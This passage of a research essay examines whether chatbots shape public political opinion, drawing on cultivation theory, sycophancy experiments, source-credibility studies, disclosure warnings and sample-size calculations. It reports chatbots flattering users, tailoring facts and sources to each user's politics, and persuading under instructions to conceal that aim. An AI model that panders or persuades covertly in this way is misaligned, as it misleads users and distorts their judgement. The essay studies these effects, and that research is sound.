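Average support rises by the same half point in three of these cases, but the gap between the camps widens in one, narrows in another and stays the same in the third, so researchers need to measure the gap as well as the average. The last row shows what George Gerbner called mainstreaming, in which different groups converge on the source's position.

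### Cultivation and mainstreaming

Gerbner's team at the University of Pennsylvania thought that American television channels all showed much the same stories, and that how long people watched therefore mattered more than which programmes they chose. The team first recorded what television showed, such as how often characters suffered violence. It then asked viewers questions with a "television answer", such as how likely they were to meet violence in a given week, and compared heavy viewers with light viewers of similar age and education. If heavy viewers gave the television answer more often, the team took the difference as a sign of cultivation.

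Under mainstreaming, which the team added to the theory in 1980, groups that disagree when they watch little television should disagree less when they watch a lot. A study published in 1982 found that liberals and conservatives who watched little television were far apart on subjects such as race and abortion. Those who watched a lot were closer together, mostly because the heavy-viewing liberals gave less liberal answers.

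Critics objected that heavy viewers differ from light viewers in many other ways. The sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the survey data in 1980 and found that most of the relationship between viewing and beliefs disappeared when he controlled for several of these differences at once. People who watched no television at all were also more fearful than light viewers, which the theory cannot easily explain.

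Mainstreaming among chatbot users would look like the last row of the table. Supporters and opponents who use a chatbot daily would be closer in opinion than similar people who seldom use one, and they would be converging on the position its answers imply. The second condition matters because any balanced source might bring people's views together, including the briefing material at a deliberative poll, where a sample of citizens discusses an issue. If two chatbots leaned differently, their heavy users should converge on different positions.

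Hirsch's objection would apply here too. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 66% of American adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 or over. So do 66% of people with high incomes and 41% of those with low incomes. Use differs less by party, at 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats. A simple comparison of users and non-users would therefore partly compare young people with old people.

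### How alike different models' answers are

Gerbner could treat television as one source because the channels resembled each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides the best-known evidence that chatbots also resemble each other. It collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. Answers to a request for a metaphor about time appeared to form only two clusters, a large one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Across all the requests, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average.

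*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes much of this. Its reanalysis of the time metaphors found one dominant image and many rarer ones, rather than two clusters. The original study had also compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to look less alike. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32% still scored above the original study's threshold for convergence. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. The reanalysis leaves open whether the hivemind exists, but a dominant image is enough to matter for influence, since most users ask once and see the most common answer.

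In the last week of Japan's February 2026 general election, researchers ran a more directly political test. They asked models which party various invented voters should support. Five models from three companies overwhelmingly directed voters with left-leaning policy views to the Japanese Communist Party, according to Stanford APARC, the university's Asia-Pacific research centre. The researchers attribute this largely to the information the models could find. Rival companies' models can therefore end up with the same lean without any coordination, because they draw on the same accessible material.

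Americans also think the models share a political slant. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked them to judge models' answers to contentious political questions. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in almost all the models, which dated from late summer 2025 or earlier. These judgements don't show that the answers persuaded anyone.

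Models are less alike when they check specific claims. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts on X that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated a claim true and the other false. Users who consulted both would have noticed some of these contradictions, but comparing answers would not reveal a slant that both models shared on a policy question.

### How far answers follow the user

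In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots tell different people different things. They had a DeepSeek model play five kinds of American, from a right-wing populist to a progressive activist, each in a cranky, a curious and a sympathetic version. The characters talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating an ideology. The chatbots recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The paper reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations, most strongly with the extreme characters.

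That range probably overstates what happens in ordinary use. Each character was instructed to win the chatbot over and to keep debating until it agreed or seemed certain never to agree. But in the German study for Medienanstalt NRW, most people opened with a single question or a few keywords. The finding about facts is more worrying than the finding about agreement, because people with different politics could receive different evidence as well as different praise.

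A chatbot may learn a user's politics from saved memory or custom instructions, without a debate. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used these two ChatGPT features to indicate a political orientation, and the answers changed to suit it, much as Geiß found with personal details in prompts. Without any political information, ChatGPT gave answers closest to those it gave left-leaning users. This would fit the fourth row of the table, where everyone gets the same lean plus an adjustment for their own politics.

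Users ask for some of the adaptation. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that in the Japanese experiment, which used 36,300 invented voters, the voter's policy views affected the recommendation more than anything else did. A voter who wants to know which party fits her views would have little use for an answer that ignored them. The models still showed a common lean, since they mostly recommended the same party to voters on the left.

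Making chatbots adapt less to each user also has a drawback. Cen, whose team questioned models throughout the 2024 campaign, suggested to Fortune (2025) that a chatbot might begin with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation develop from there. That would make echo chambers less likely, but any slant in the generic answer would reach everybody.

### What agreement does to opinions

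*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest evidence of reinforcement. In three experiments, 3,285 Americans talked to chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or health care. Short conversations with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views made those views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot instructed to challenge them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased.

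Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, explains that the first two experiments also included a chatbot with no special instructions. This version is the most relevant to everyday use, and according to a summary by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, it had no effect on political attitudes.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts instead of politics. Eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with either a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, or a less agreeable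 one. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends.

The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the sycophantic version made people more stubborn than they would have been alone. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included such a group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions that could go one of two ways, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to back a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none before deciding.

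The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Yet it brought the two sides' choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The gap narrowed significantly in ten of the thirty kinds of decision and widened in one. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people apart. Making it more sycophantic weakened the convergence, but people still ended up no further apart than those without a chatbot.

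One explanation is that people already know most of the arguments for their own side. If a chatbot gives a user eight arguments she agrees with and five she doesn't, she may learn more from the five. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise think that useful information outweighed the flattery, and accuracy did improve on questions with a correct answer. But most of their participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier, about tasks unrelated to party politics, and opinions on abortion are probably harder to change.

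Participants also became more confident in their decisions. This may help reconcile these results with *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), in which 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An unmodified chatbot inflated their confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Chatbots may often make people more confident without moving the two sides further apart.

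### Tone and information

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested spoken conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o in an experiment with 616 people in Britain. The topic was whether feminism has gone too far, rated from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). For about ten minutes, the model maintained either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or it talked without an assigned stance. A control group recorded their own views without any AI.

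| What the model did | Change in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Maintained "not far enough" | −0.96 |
| Had no assigned stance | −0.37 |
| Maintained "too far" | +0.38 |

The model without a stance flattered users or avoided challenging them in 98% of its conversations, yet it moved them in one direction on average. It had more effect on people who disagreed with its apparent lean. By the study's estimates, two people who started 5 points apart would finish about 5.1 points apart in the control group and about 4.5 points apart after talking to this model. Mainstreaming involves this kind of convergence, though here each person had only one conversation, with an old model, about one subject.

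Sycophancy had no relationship with opinion change, but conversations that contained it felt more pleasant and more persuasive. These findings are limited evidence because the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random, and at least 87% of conversations in every group contained it, which left few without it for comparison.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) randomly assigned participants to receive search results that favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The results had either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. Slanted information had a strong effect on participants' attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker in people who had already come across ranked-choice voting.

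Rathje and colleagues found a similar division when they separated facts from validation. One-sided facts accounted for the more extreme opinions, and validation accounted for the enjoyment. So a chatbot that flatters everyone but gives them all the same facts will probably act more like a single message than it appears to. One that selects different facts for each side is more likely to reinforce what each side already believes. For that reason, the differences in sources and confidence in Bisbee and colleagues' audit matter more than the chatbot's friendly tone.

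Facts that favour the other side can persuade people, at least on unfamiliar subjects. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) assigned Americans a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without telling them which. They discussed little-known issues with it, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Their opinions moved towards the chatbot's side even when it conflicted with their own party's.

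### Choosing a chatbot by its politics

Chatbots could also reinforce people's views without adapting to them, if people chose chatbots that shared their politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...*, let 293 Americans choose between two fact-checking chatbots, one whose example sources included *The Guardian* and MSNBC and one whose example sources included Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the chatbot with left-leaning sources, as did three-quarters of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the one with right-leaning sources.

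In a companion experiment, 412 people had to use both. Fact-checks changed their trust in headlines in the expected direction even when the chatbot's politics differed from their own. The mismatch mattered only slightly, and only for true headlines that suited the other side.

The real market offers less choice than this experiment did. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% use Gemini and 8% use Grok. Grok attracts Republicans on X, but Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants judged its answers more left-wing than those of any other model they rated. Some people who chose Grok for its reputation may therefore have been getting answers with much the same political lean as everyone else. That could change, since AI companies are becoming more entangled in partisan politics, as Brookings'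 *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes.

Companies might instead compete by making one product more agreeable to everyone. Participants in Rathje's and Cheng's studies preferred sycophantic chatbots, but those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These findings are compatible if people want a chatbot about as agreeable as the ones they already have. Neutrality may sell too. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that many models can take a more neutral stance that more users trust.

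*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* uses an economic model to identify a further harm of pleasing users. An AI that gives weight to how users feel will tilt its advice towards what they want to believe. Users who don't recognise the tilt mistake the AI's agreement for information. Those who do can correct for it, but they still learn less because the advice depends less closely on the facts.

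### When the model changes

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it described as "noticeably more sycophantic". An update like this could move a chatbot's users from the second row of the earlier table to the fourth, even if the users and their questions stayed the same. Other updates could reverse the lean overnight, say from +0.5 points to −0.5.

Updates have not made chatbots steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and saw no clear trend over time. But individual versions can differ, as the GPT-4o update did.

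Frequent updates could even reduce a chatbot's long-run influence. Suppose a company replaces its model four times a year and each version has an independent lean of about 0.5 points. Over five years and 20 versions, the average lean would typically be 0.5 ÷ √20, or about 0.11 points. Television as Gerbner described it did not average out this way, because its stories stayed much the same. But chatbot versions that share training text and company policies will tend to lean the same way, and a shift a month before an election would leave no time for later versions to offset it.

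### A test with real accounts

To find out which pattern is right, researchers would need to see what deployed chatbots tell users who have revealed their politics in earlier conversations. Volunteers on both sides of the inheritance tax debate could ask the same questions from their own accounts, with memory switched on so that months of chat history could affect the answers. The researchers would record which facts and sources each answer included. Repeating the questions from new accounts would show how much of any difference came from memory.

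The average slant across both camps would measure the chatbot's lean, and the difference between the camps would show how much it adapts to users' views. A study would need about 350 people in each camp to reliably detect that the chatbot told 70% of opponents and 60% of supporters about forced farm sales.

The same volunteers would then repeat the questions after every model update. If the chatbot's answers to both camps shifted together, both would be receiving something close to one message, which the company would have changed for everyone. If the answers each camp received continued to favour its own side after each update, that would support the limited-effects prediction. To tell whether the answers influenced opinions, the researchers would also have to ask the volunteers what they thought of the tax each time, and compare their views with those of similar people who had not used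 the chatbot.

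## Whether users believe the chatbot, and whether warnings and rivals cancel its influence

A chatbot with a consistent lean changes users' opinions only if they believe it and nothing else they hear undoes the effect. Under the limited-effects model, people would discount a source they distrust, and opponents would answer its arguments. A powerful-effects theorist can reply that most users see no reason to distrust a chatbot, and that opponents can't answer arguments made in conversations they never saw.

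### Oppenheimer and *Pravda*

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment on trust in a source. Yale history students read short articles on four current disputes, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Some saw the physicist Robert Oppenheimer named as the source at the end of the submarine article, and others saw the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* named at the end of the same article. About 94% of the class considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

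When an article carried a trusted name, a net 23.0% of readers across the four topics moved towards its position, compared with 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. Yet both groups learned the facts about equally well, answering 84% and 82% of the quiz questions correctly. Hovland and Weiss imagined the reader thinking, "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it." In Zaller's terms, a distrusted name lowered acceptance but not reception.

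These results come from only 61 students, and they varied a great deal by topic. On one topic, Oppenheimer changed a net 36% of opinions and *Pravda* none, but on the future of cinemas, a distrusted gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine.

### The sleeper effect

Four weeks later, the advantage of the trusted sources had disappeared. Agreement with them had fallen and agreement with the distrusted sources had risen, so the net changes were about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. The delayed gain for distrusted sources is called the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought readers remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source, and so lost their reason for rejecting it.

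Other researchers struggled to reproduce this. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) called the effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". In its experiments, the effect mostly appeared when readers learned after reading the message, not before, that the source was unreliable. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets and found an average rise of only 0.08 standard deviations, the same as among people who had read no message. The rise was about 0.25 when the discrediting information came last and the audience was able and motivated to think about the message, but there was no reliable rise when that information came first.

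If this holds for chatbots, the timing of a warning matters. Someone who sees a warning before a conversation should keep discounting what she read. If she instead learns a week later that a campaign had instructed the chatbot, she may dismiss its arguments at first, then gradually be persuaded again as she remembers the farm sales but forgets the campaign's role. The warning studies described below can't test this, because they all put the warning first and measured opinions straight after the conversation.

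### What users think they are talking to

Yale students in 1951 knew what *Pravda* was and whose side it took, but chatbot users have much less information about their source. A chatbot has no obvious personal stake, such as a political candidacy or ownership of farmland, and the same model can answer on behalf of its developer in one window and a political campaign in another. In one American experiment, most people in the comparison group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias.

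Some researchers think that chatbots persuade partly because they seem neutral. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested related ideas with people who believed conspiracy theories. Across three pooled experiments, the chatbot's arguments worked better on people who trusted AI more. But even among people with fairly low trust, belief fell by 10.7 points out of 100 relative to people who had chatted about something else. Removing facts and reasoned argument from the chatbot's replies made a much bigger difference, reducing the drop in belief from 10.9 points to 3.8. Trust in AI therefore seems to help persuasion but doesn't seem essential to it.

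That result treats trust as a single number. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object to this kind of simplification in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. They argue that experimenters treat the chatbot as the same stimulus for everyone, when one user may imagine an expert with access to all available knowledge and another a company mouthpiece. If researchers don't ask people what they think they are talking to, they may attribute to the arguments an effect that depended on how users pictured the chatbot.

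Wardle and her colleagues read transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, much as they might a gullible person. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. Another complained that it took anything written down as the truth. Others argued that liberals had programmed all chatbots, or refused to go on debating with "a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

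The transcripts show that people have these pictures of AI, but not how much the pictures affect persuasion, because someone who has already decided not to change their mind may use any available objection. The criticism doesn't undermine the average effects in randomised experiments, since both groups include people with all sorts of ideas about AI. But it does make those averages harder to apply to other countries or later years, where people may picture chatbots differently. A better test is to randomly vary how people picture the chatbot and see whether persuasion changes too.

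### Telling people that the chatbot is biased

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports such a test, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 American participants. Each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation.

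Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and the other three read accurate notices. The second group read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, and the third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. The fourth also read about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician they would probably dislike. Republicans learned that Altman had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and Democrats that he had given a million dollars to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

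The strongest notice cut persuasion by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely abandoned their original belief fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw this notice still paid attention, and they wrote more and argued back more than the comparison group. This fits the old finding that distrust reduces acceptance of a message rather than attention to it. The general notice about bias made no detectable difference.

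In this experiment the chatbot defended the expert consensus and had instructions to be truthful, so the notices left more people holding mistaken beliefs. A politician who tells supporters that a chatbot is against them could therefore weaken its influence even if the accusation is unfair. Such warnings could limit manipulation by chatbots, but they could also make chatbots less effective at correcting misconceptions.

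### Warnings about persuasion and labels about AI

In two studies published in September 2026, Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warning did not mention party politics. In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and the same warning reduced the effect by 3.2 points. The second estimate falls just short of statistical significance, with a range from a 6.5-point reduction to a tiny increase. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect.

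Orchinik and Rand summarise this as a 48% reduction, with a range of 37% to 60%, but the percentage depends on how they averaged. When they pooled the results in points, the warnings removed 2.1 points, while people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. That ratio is also rough, because the two averages may weight the studies differently. The warnings clearly help, but the reduction may be less than half.

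Simply labelling a message as AI-written has much less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some were not told who wrote it. The messages moved support by almost 10 points on average, and the shift did not differ significantly between the three groups.

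Earlier results were less uniform. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of an argument poorly predict whether it changes their opinions, and their own study measured opinions directly.

In July 2026 the British experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* compared a label with a disclosure of the chatbot's purpose. All 1,500 participants talked to the same persuasive chatbot. It moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with a prominent one, and 6.3 points when participants also read the instructions it was following.

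| What people read beforehand | Study | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote this message | Gallegos and colleagues | None detectable |
| This chatbot is an AI | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | None detectable |
| AI can be biased, with no direction given | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detectable |
| The AI will try to change your mind | Costello and colleagues | 17% lower, possibly by chance |
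| Its training data favour the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% lower |
| The same, plus its maker's politics | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% lower |
| AI can be prompted to persuade, and may be selective | Orchinik and Rand | 46% lower |
| The chatbot's actual instructions | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | About 50% lower |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the subjects, models and scales differ. The fourth row is the main evidence that warnings do little to reduce a chatbot's influence. Only 132 people in that study saw the warning, and it could reliably detect only a reduction of more than half, but its best estimate of the reduction is small. Conspiracy theories may be a special case, since the evidence is usually so one-sided that knowing the chatbot's aim gives people little reason to doubt its facts.

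### Why a label and a warning work differently

One explanation is that people already know they are talking to an AI without the label, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the British experiment, at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. But only 31% of the people who read Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled message thought an AI had written it, so the label was new information to most readers, and it still made no difference.

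A better explanation is that knowing who wrote an argument helps readers only if they can infer from it how the author chose the facts. "An AI wrote this" gives them no reason to think anything is missing. The notices that worked all gave people a reason to expect a one-sided case, either because someone might have instructed the chatbot to persuade or because its training data came from the other side. This would also explain why a general admission that AI can be biased had no effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. People could not tell which claims to doubt, and may have read the notice as an ordinary disclaimer.

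The British results complicate this a little. The experiment presented the chatbot to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who saw no disclosure had a hint of its motive. The disclosure also quoted an instruction to hide the goal of persuading, so some participants may have been reacting to the concealment rather than the motive. The experiment can't separate the two.

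Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required the weaker notice since 2 August 2026, so providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. A rule that campaigns must disclose a chatbot's instructions would probably do more, at least until users got used to the notices and stopped reading them, but it would depend on campaigns telling the truth. It would also do nothing about a chatbot whose answers favor one side without instructions, because its developer has no persuasive purpose to disclose and may not know about the bias.

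### When both sides get a hearing

Even a trusted source may have little net influence if its opponents are equally persuasive. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, studied competing frames, which present the same issue but emphasise different considerations. They asked adults and students about managing urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. For example, a frame about free speech favours allowing the rally, while one about public safety favours banning it. Strong frames from opposing sides often cancelled each other out. When one frame was stronger, it tended to move opinion in its direction, and a frame's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated.

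Most chatbot experiments leave out this competition. Hackenburg and colleagues describe politics and fundraising as fields in which rivals compete to persuade the same people, but each participant in their contest between chatbots and debaters talked to only one persuader. The chatbots' lead over humans shows that they would probably have the stronger case, but the experiment did not measure how much influence would remain after people had heard both sides. If both sides used equally good chatbots, much of the effect might cancel. If only one side had a good chatbot, Chong and Druckman's results suggest that its opponents could not make up the difference by repeating weaker arguments.

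### Answering a message that nobody else saw

Researchers in such experiments make sure that the competing frames reach everyone. In ordinary life, a rebuttal may not reach the people who heard the original claim. Suppose, hypothetically, that a claim about the inheritance tax moves people by 10 points and a good reply reduces that effect by 8 among those who hear it. If the claim was on television and the reply reaches seven viewers in ten, an average effect of 4.4 points remains. If the claim came up in private conversations and the reply reaches only two users in ten, 8.4 points remain. Privacy could therefore nearly double the influence of an equally persuasive message. It would give a chatbot some of the benefits of what Lazarsfeld and Merton called monopolization, without anyone silencing the opposition.

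How far this happens depends on what the chatbot says. Opponents can answer a familiar argument without seeing the chatbot make it. The finance ministry will publish its revenue estimate anyway, and a user who has read about forced farm sales may hear the estimate on the evening news. But a specific false claim can go unanswered. If a chatbot tells one user that the tax starts at half the real threshold, no minister will know to correct it. Even a rival who saw the transcripts would struggle to answer every claim, because persuasive chatbots make dozens in a conversation, many of them inaccurate.

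A campaign can also question its rival's chatbot just as voters do, and American parties already pay attention to what the main chatbots say about them. Such questioning should reveal common arguments and repeated errors, but not answers that depend on a particular user's history.

Users could get the other side by asking the chatbot for it or by using a second chatbot, unless they choose both chatbots for their political leanings. Most people in the German study typed short, single questions, which give little sign that they routinely seek the other side, though the study examined opening prompts and people may ask later.

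Family and friends are another source of counter-arguments. Costello and colleagues asked participants how many people close to them shared their conspiracy belief. Among those with the most support, the chatbot still reduced belief by 7.3 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and there was no clear sign that this support weakened its effect. But the researchers measured belief before family and friends had a chance to reply to the chatbot's arguments.

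In minor races, voters depend most on a chatbot and get the least protection from other sources. A candidate for county office would want to correct a chatbot that misdescribed her record, but she may have no way of finding out that it did.

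## How to measure a chatbot's influence on the public

In 1959 Carl Hovland, one of the psychologists behind the Oppenheimer and *Pravda* experiment, tried to explain why experiments and surveys gave such different measures of persuasion. In experiments, a single message influenced a third to a half of the audience. In surveys of people who had followed the media at home, hardly anyone seemed to have changed their views. *Hovland, Carl I* (updated 2018), an encyclopedia entry by his former colleague Irving Janis, summarises his explanation. Experimenters had captive audiences and often picked remote or unfamiliar subjects, while survey researchers interviewed people who had chosen what to read and who cared about the issues. Experimenters also usually asked for opinions soon after the message, whereas survey interviewers came much later.

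Research on chatbots shows a similar gap between experimental and survey results. In experiments, chatbots have moved opinions by 10 points or more, but Geiß's small survey of Norwegian voters suggested that they had little impact on the 2025 election.

### Hovland's reasons applied to chatbots

Forced exposure is the easiest of Hovland's reasons to recognise. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* assigned people to a conversation of up to 500 seconds. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, predicts in The Spokesman-Review that campaigns will find it very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots at all. The experts who expected a video to keep only 14% of its effect when shown as an unskippable advert made the same kind of allowance for captive audiences.

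The timing of measurement matters because the effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions again as soon as the conversation ended, but a survey a month later would have found less than half of the change.

Those participants were also randomly assigned an issue from a long list, and few people can have had firm views on most of them. Researchers who survey people about media influence have usually asked about votes. As Hovland would have expected, the chatbots Lin and colleagues tested had a much smaller effect on Americans' views of Harris and Trump.

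Self-selection may have the opposite effect with chatbots from the one he described. People who chose a newspaper tended to agree with it already, but many people who ask a chatbot about a tax are unsure what to think. Researchers could test this by letting some participants choose a topic and assigning one to others, then randomly giving half of each group a chatbot and the other half a search engine without AI summaries. If the chatbot had a larger effect on those who chose their topic, experiments with assigned topics would understate its influence on people who seek it out. Luettgau and colleagues compared a chatbot with a search engine, but only on topics they had assigned.

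Surveys have faults too. Larry Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, explains that people who follow the media may have held different opinions from everyone else to begin with. When researchers instead track public opinion over time, they usually can't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the events it reported. Hovland advised combining experiments with surveys, and most of the promising study designs for chatbots do so.

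### The persuasion rate

Experimenters usually report a treatment effect, the average difference in outcome between people assigned to a message and people assigned to a comparison condition. This is hard to compare across media, because a leaflet that nobody opens and a leaflet that nobody believes can have the same treatment effect. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, therefore convert results into persuasion rates:

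**persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already convinced**

Suppose researchers encourage a random half of their sample to ask a chatbot about the inheritance tax. In the encouraged half, 70% do so, compared with 30% in the other half. Opposition to the tax ends up 2 percentage points higher in the encouraged half, and half the sample would have opposed it anyway. Dividing 2 by 0.4, the gap in chatbot use, gives 5 points. Dividing that by 0.5, the share who would not have opposed the tax anyway, gives a persuasion rate of 10%. This means the chatbot changed the minds of one in ten people who used it and did not already oppose the tax.

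Dividing by the share of people reached and by the share who would not have acted anyway can turn a small effect into a much higher persuasion rate. In a 1998 election in New Haven, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%. But canvassers reached only 27% of the households they meant to visit, and more than half of the people there would not have voted without a visit. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate at 15.6%, compared with 1.0% for one to three mailed cards with the same content.

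In a typical chatbot experiment, everyone in one group talks to the persuasive chatbot and nobody in the other group does, so the exposure gap is 100 percentage points. If half the sample is already convinced, a 13-point effect gives a persuasion rate of 26%. That rate applies only to people whom researchers paid to talk to the chatbot.

The formula requires the share of people who would hold the opinion without any message. Researchers can seldom observe this, so they usually substitute the share in the comparison group. This substitution is reasonable when few people in that group have seen the message or when its effect is small. The formula also assumes that exposure is random and that the message is equally likely to persuade anyone it reaches. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual measure often overstates the true rate.

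A persuasion rate can also miss much of a chatbot's influence. It would be zero if a chatbot converted equal numbers on each side, or made both sides more certain without anyone switching, so researchers need to record the spread of opinion too. They also need to question people again later, because media effects vary in how soon they appear and how long they last. *Twentieth-Century Media Effects Research* (McDonald, 2004) quotes Lazarsfeld as saying that some effects occur through "complicated chains", in which the media change an institution and the institution then affects people.

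### Why polls miss small shifts

A chatbot that moved average support for the tax by half a point on a 100-point scale would matter in a close vote, but an ordinary poll would not detect it. The number of people a study needs depends on how much opinions differ to begin with. A common formula is:

**people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²**

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size. With a standard deviation of 25 points and an effect of 0.5 points, the study needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 / 0.5)², or 39,200, people in each group. Two polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect only changes of about 3.1 points or more.

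Researchers can use a smaller sample if they also ask the same people the question beforehand. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, using the earlier one as a statistical control multiplies the required sample by 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, which leaves about 14,100 people per group. Subtracting the earlier answer from the later one requires slightly more, about 15,700. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design* warns that subtraction helps only when the earlier answer strongly predicts the later one. At a correlation of 0.4, subtraction would require about 47,000 people per group, more than if researchers had not asked the question beforehand.

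*The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) recommends combining a survey before the treatment with other ways to cut an experiment's cost, including interviewing online, averaging several questions about the same attitude, and giving the comparison group an unrelated message. The unrelated message lets researchers compare people who would have answered the door in either case. Each method saves more when used with the others.

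The study needs even more people if many of them ignore the encouragement. Suppose the chatbot moves its users by half a point, but encouragement raises use by only 40 percentage points. The difference between the groups is then 0.2 points, and detecting it takes about 88,000 people per group, even when the analysis uses their earlier answers. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a large advertising experiment that covered more than 1.5 million Yahoo users. Only 64% of the people assigned to see a retailer's ads saw them. The assigned group bought 3% more than the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

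Pollock (2014) cites John Zaller's complaint that many media studies have too few participants to find the effects they look for, along with other critics' doubts about people's reports of what they read and watch. A survey of a thousand voters could therefore find no sign of chatbot influence even if chatbots had enough influence to decide an election.

### When nearly everyone is exposed

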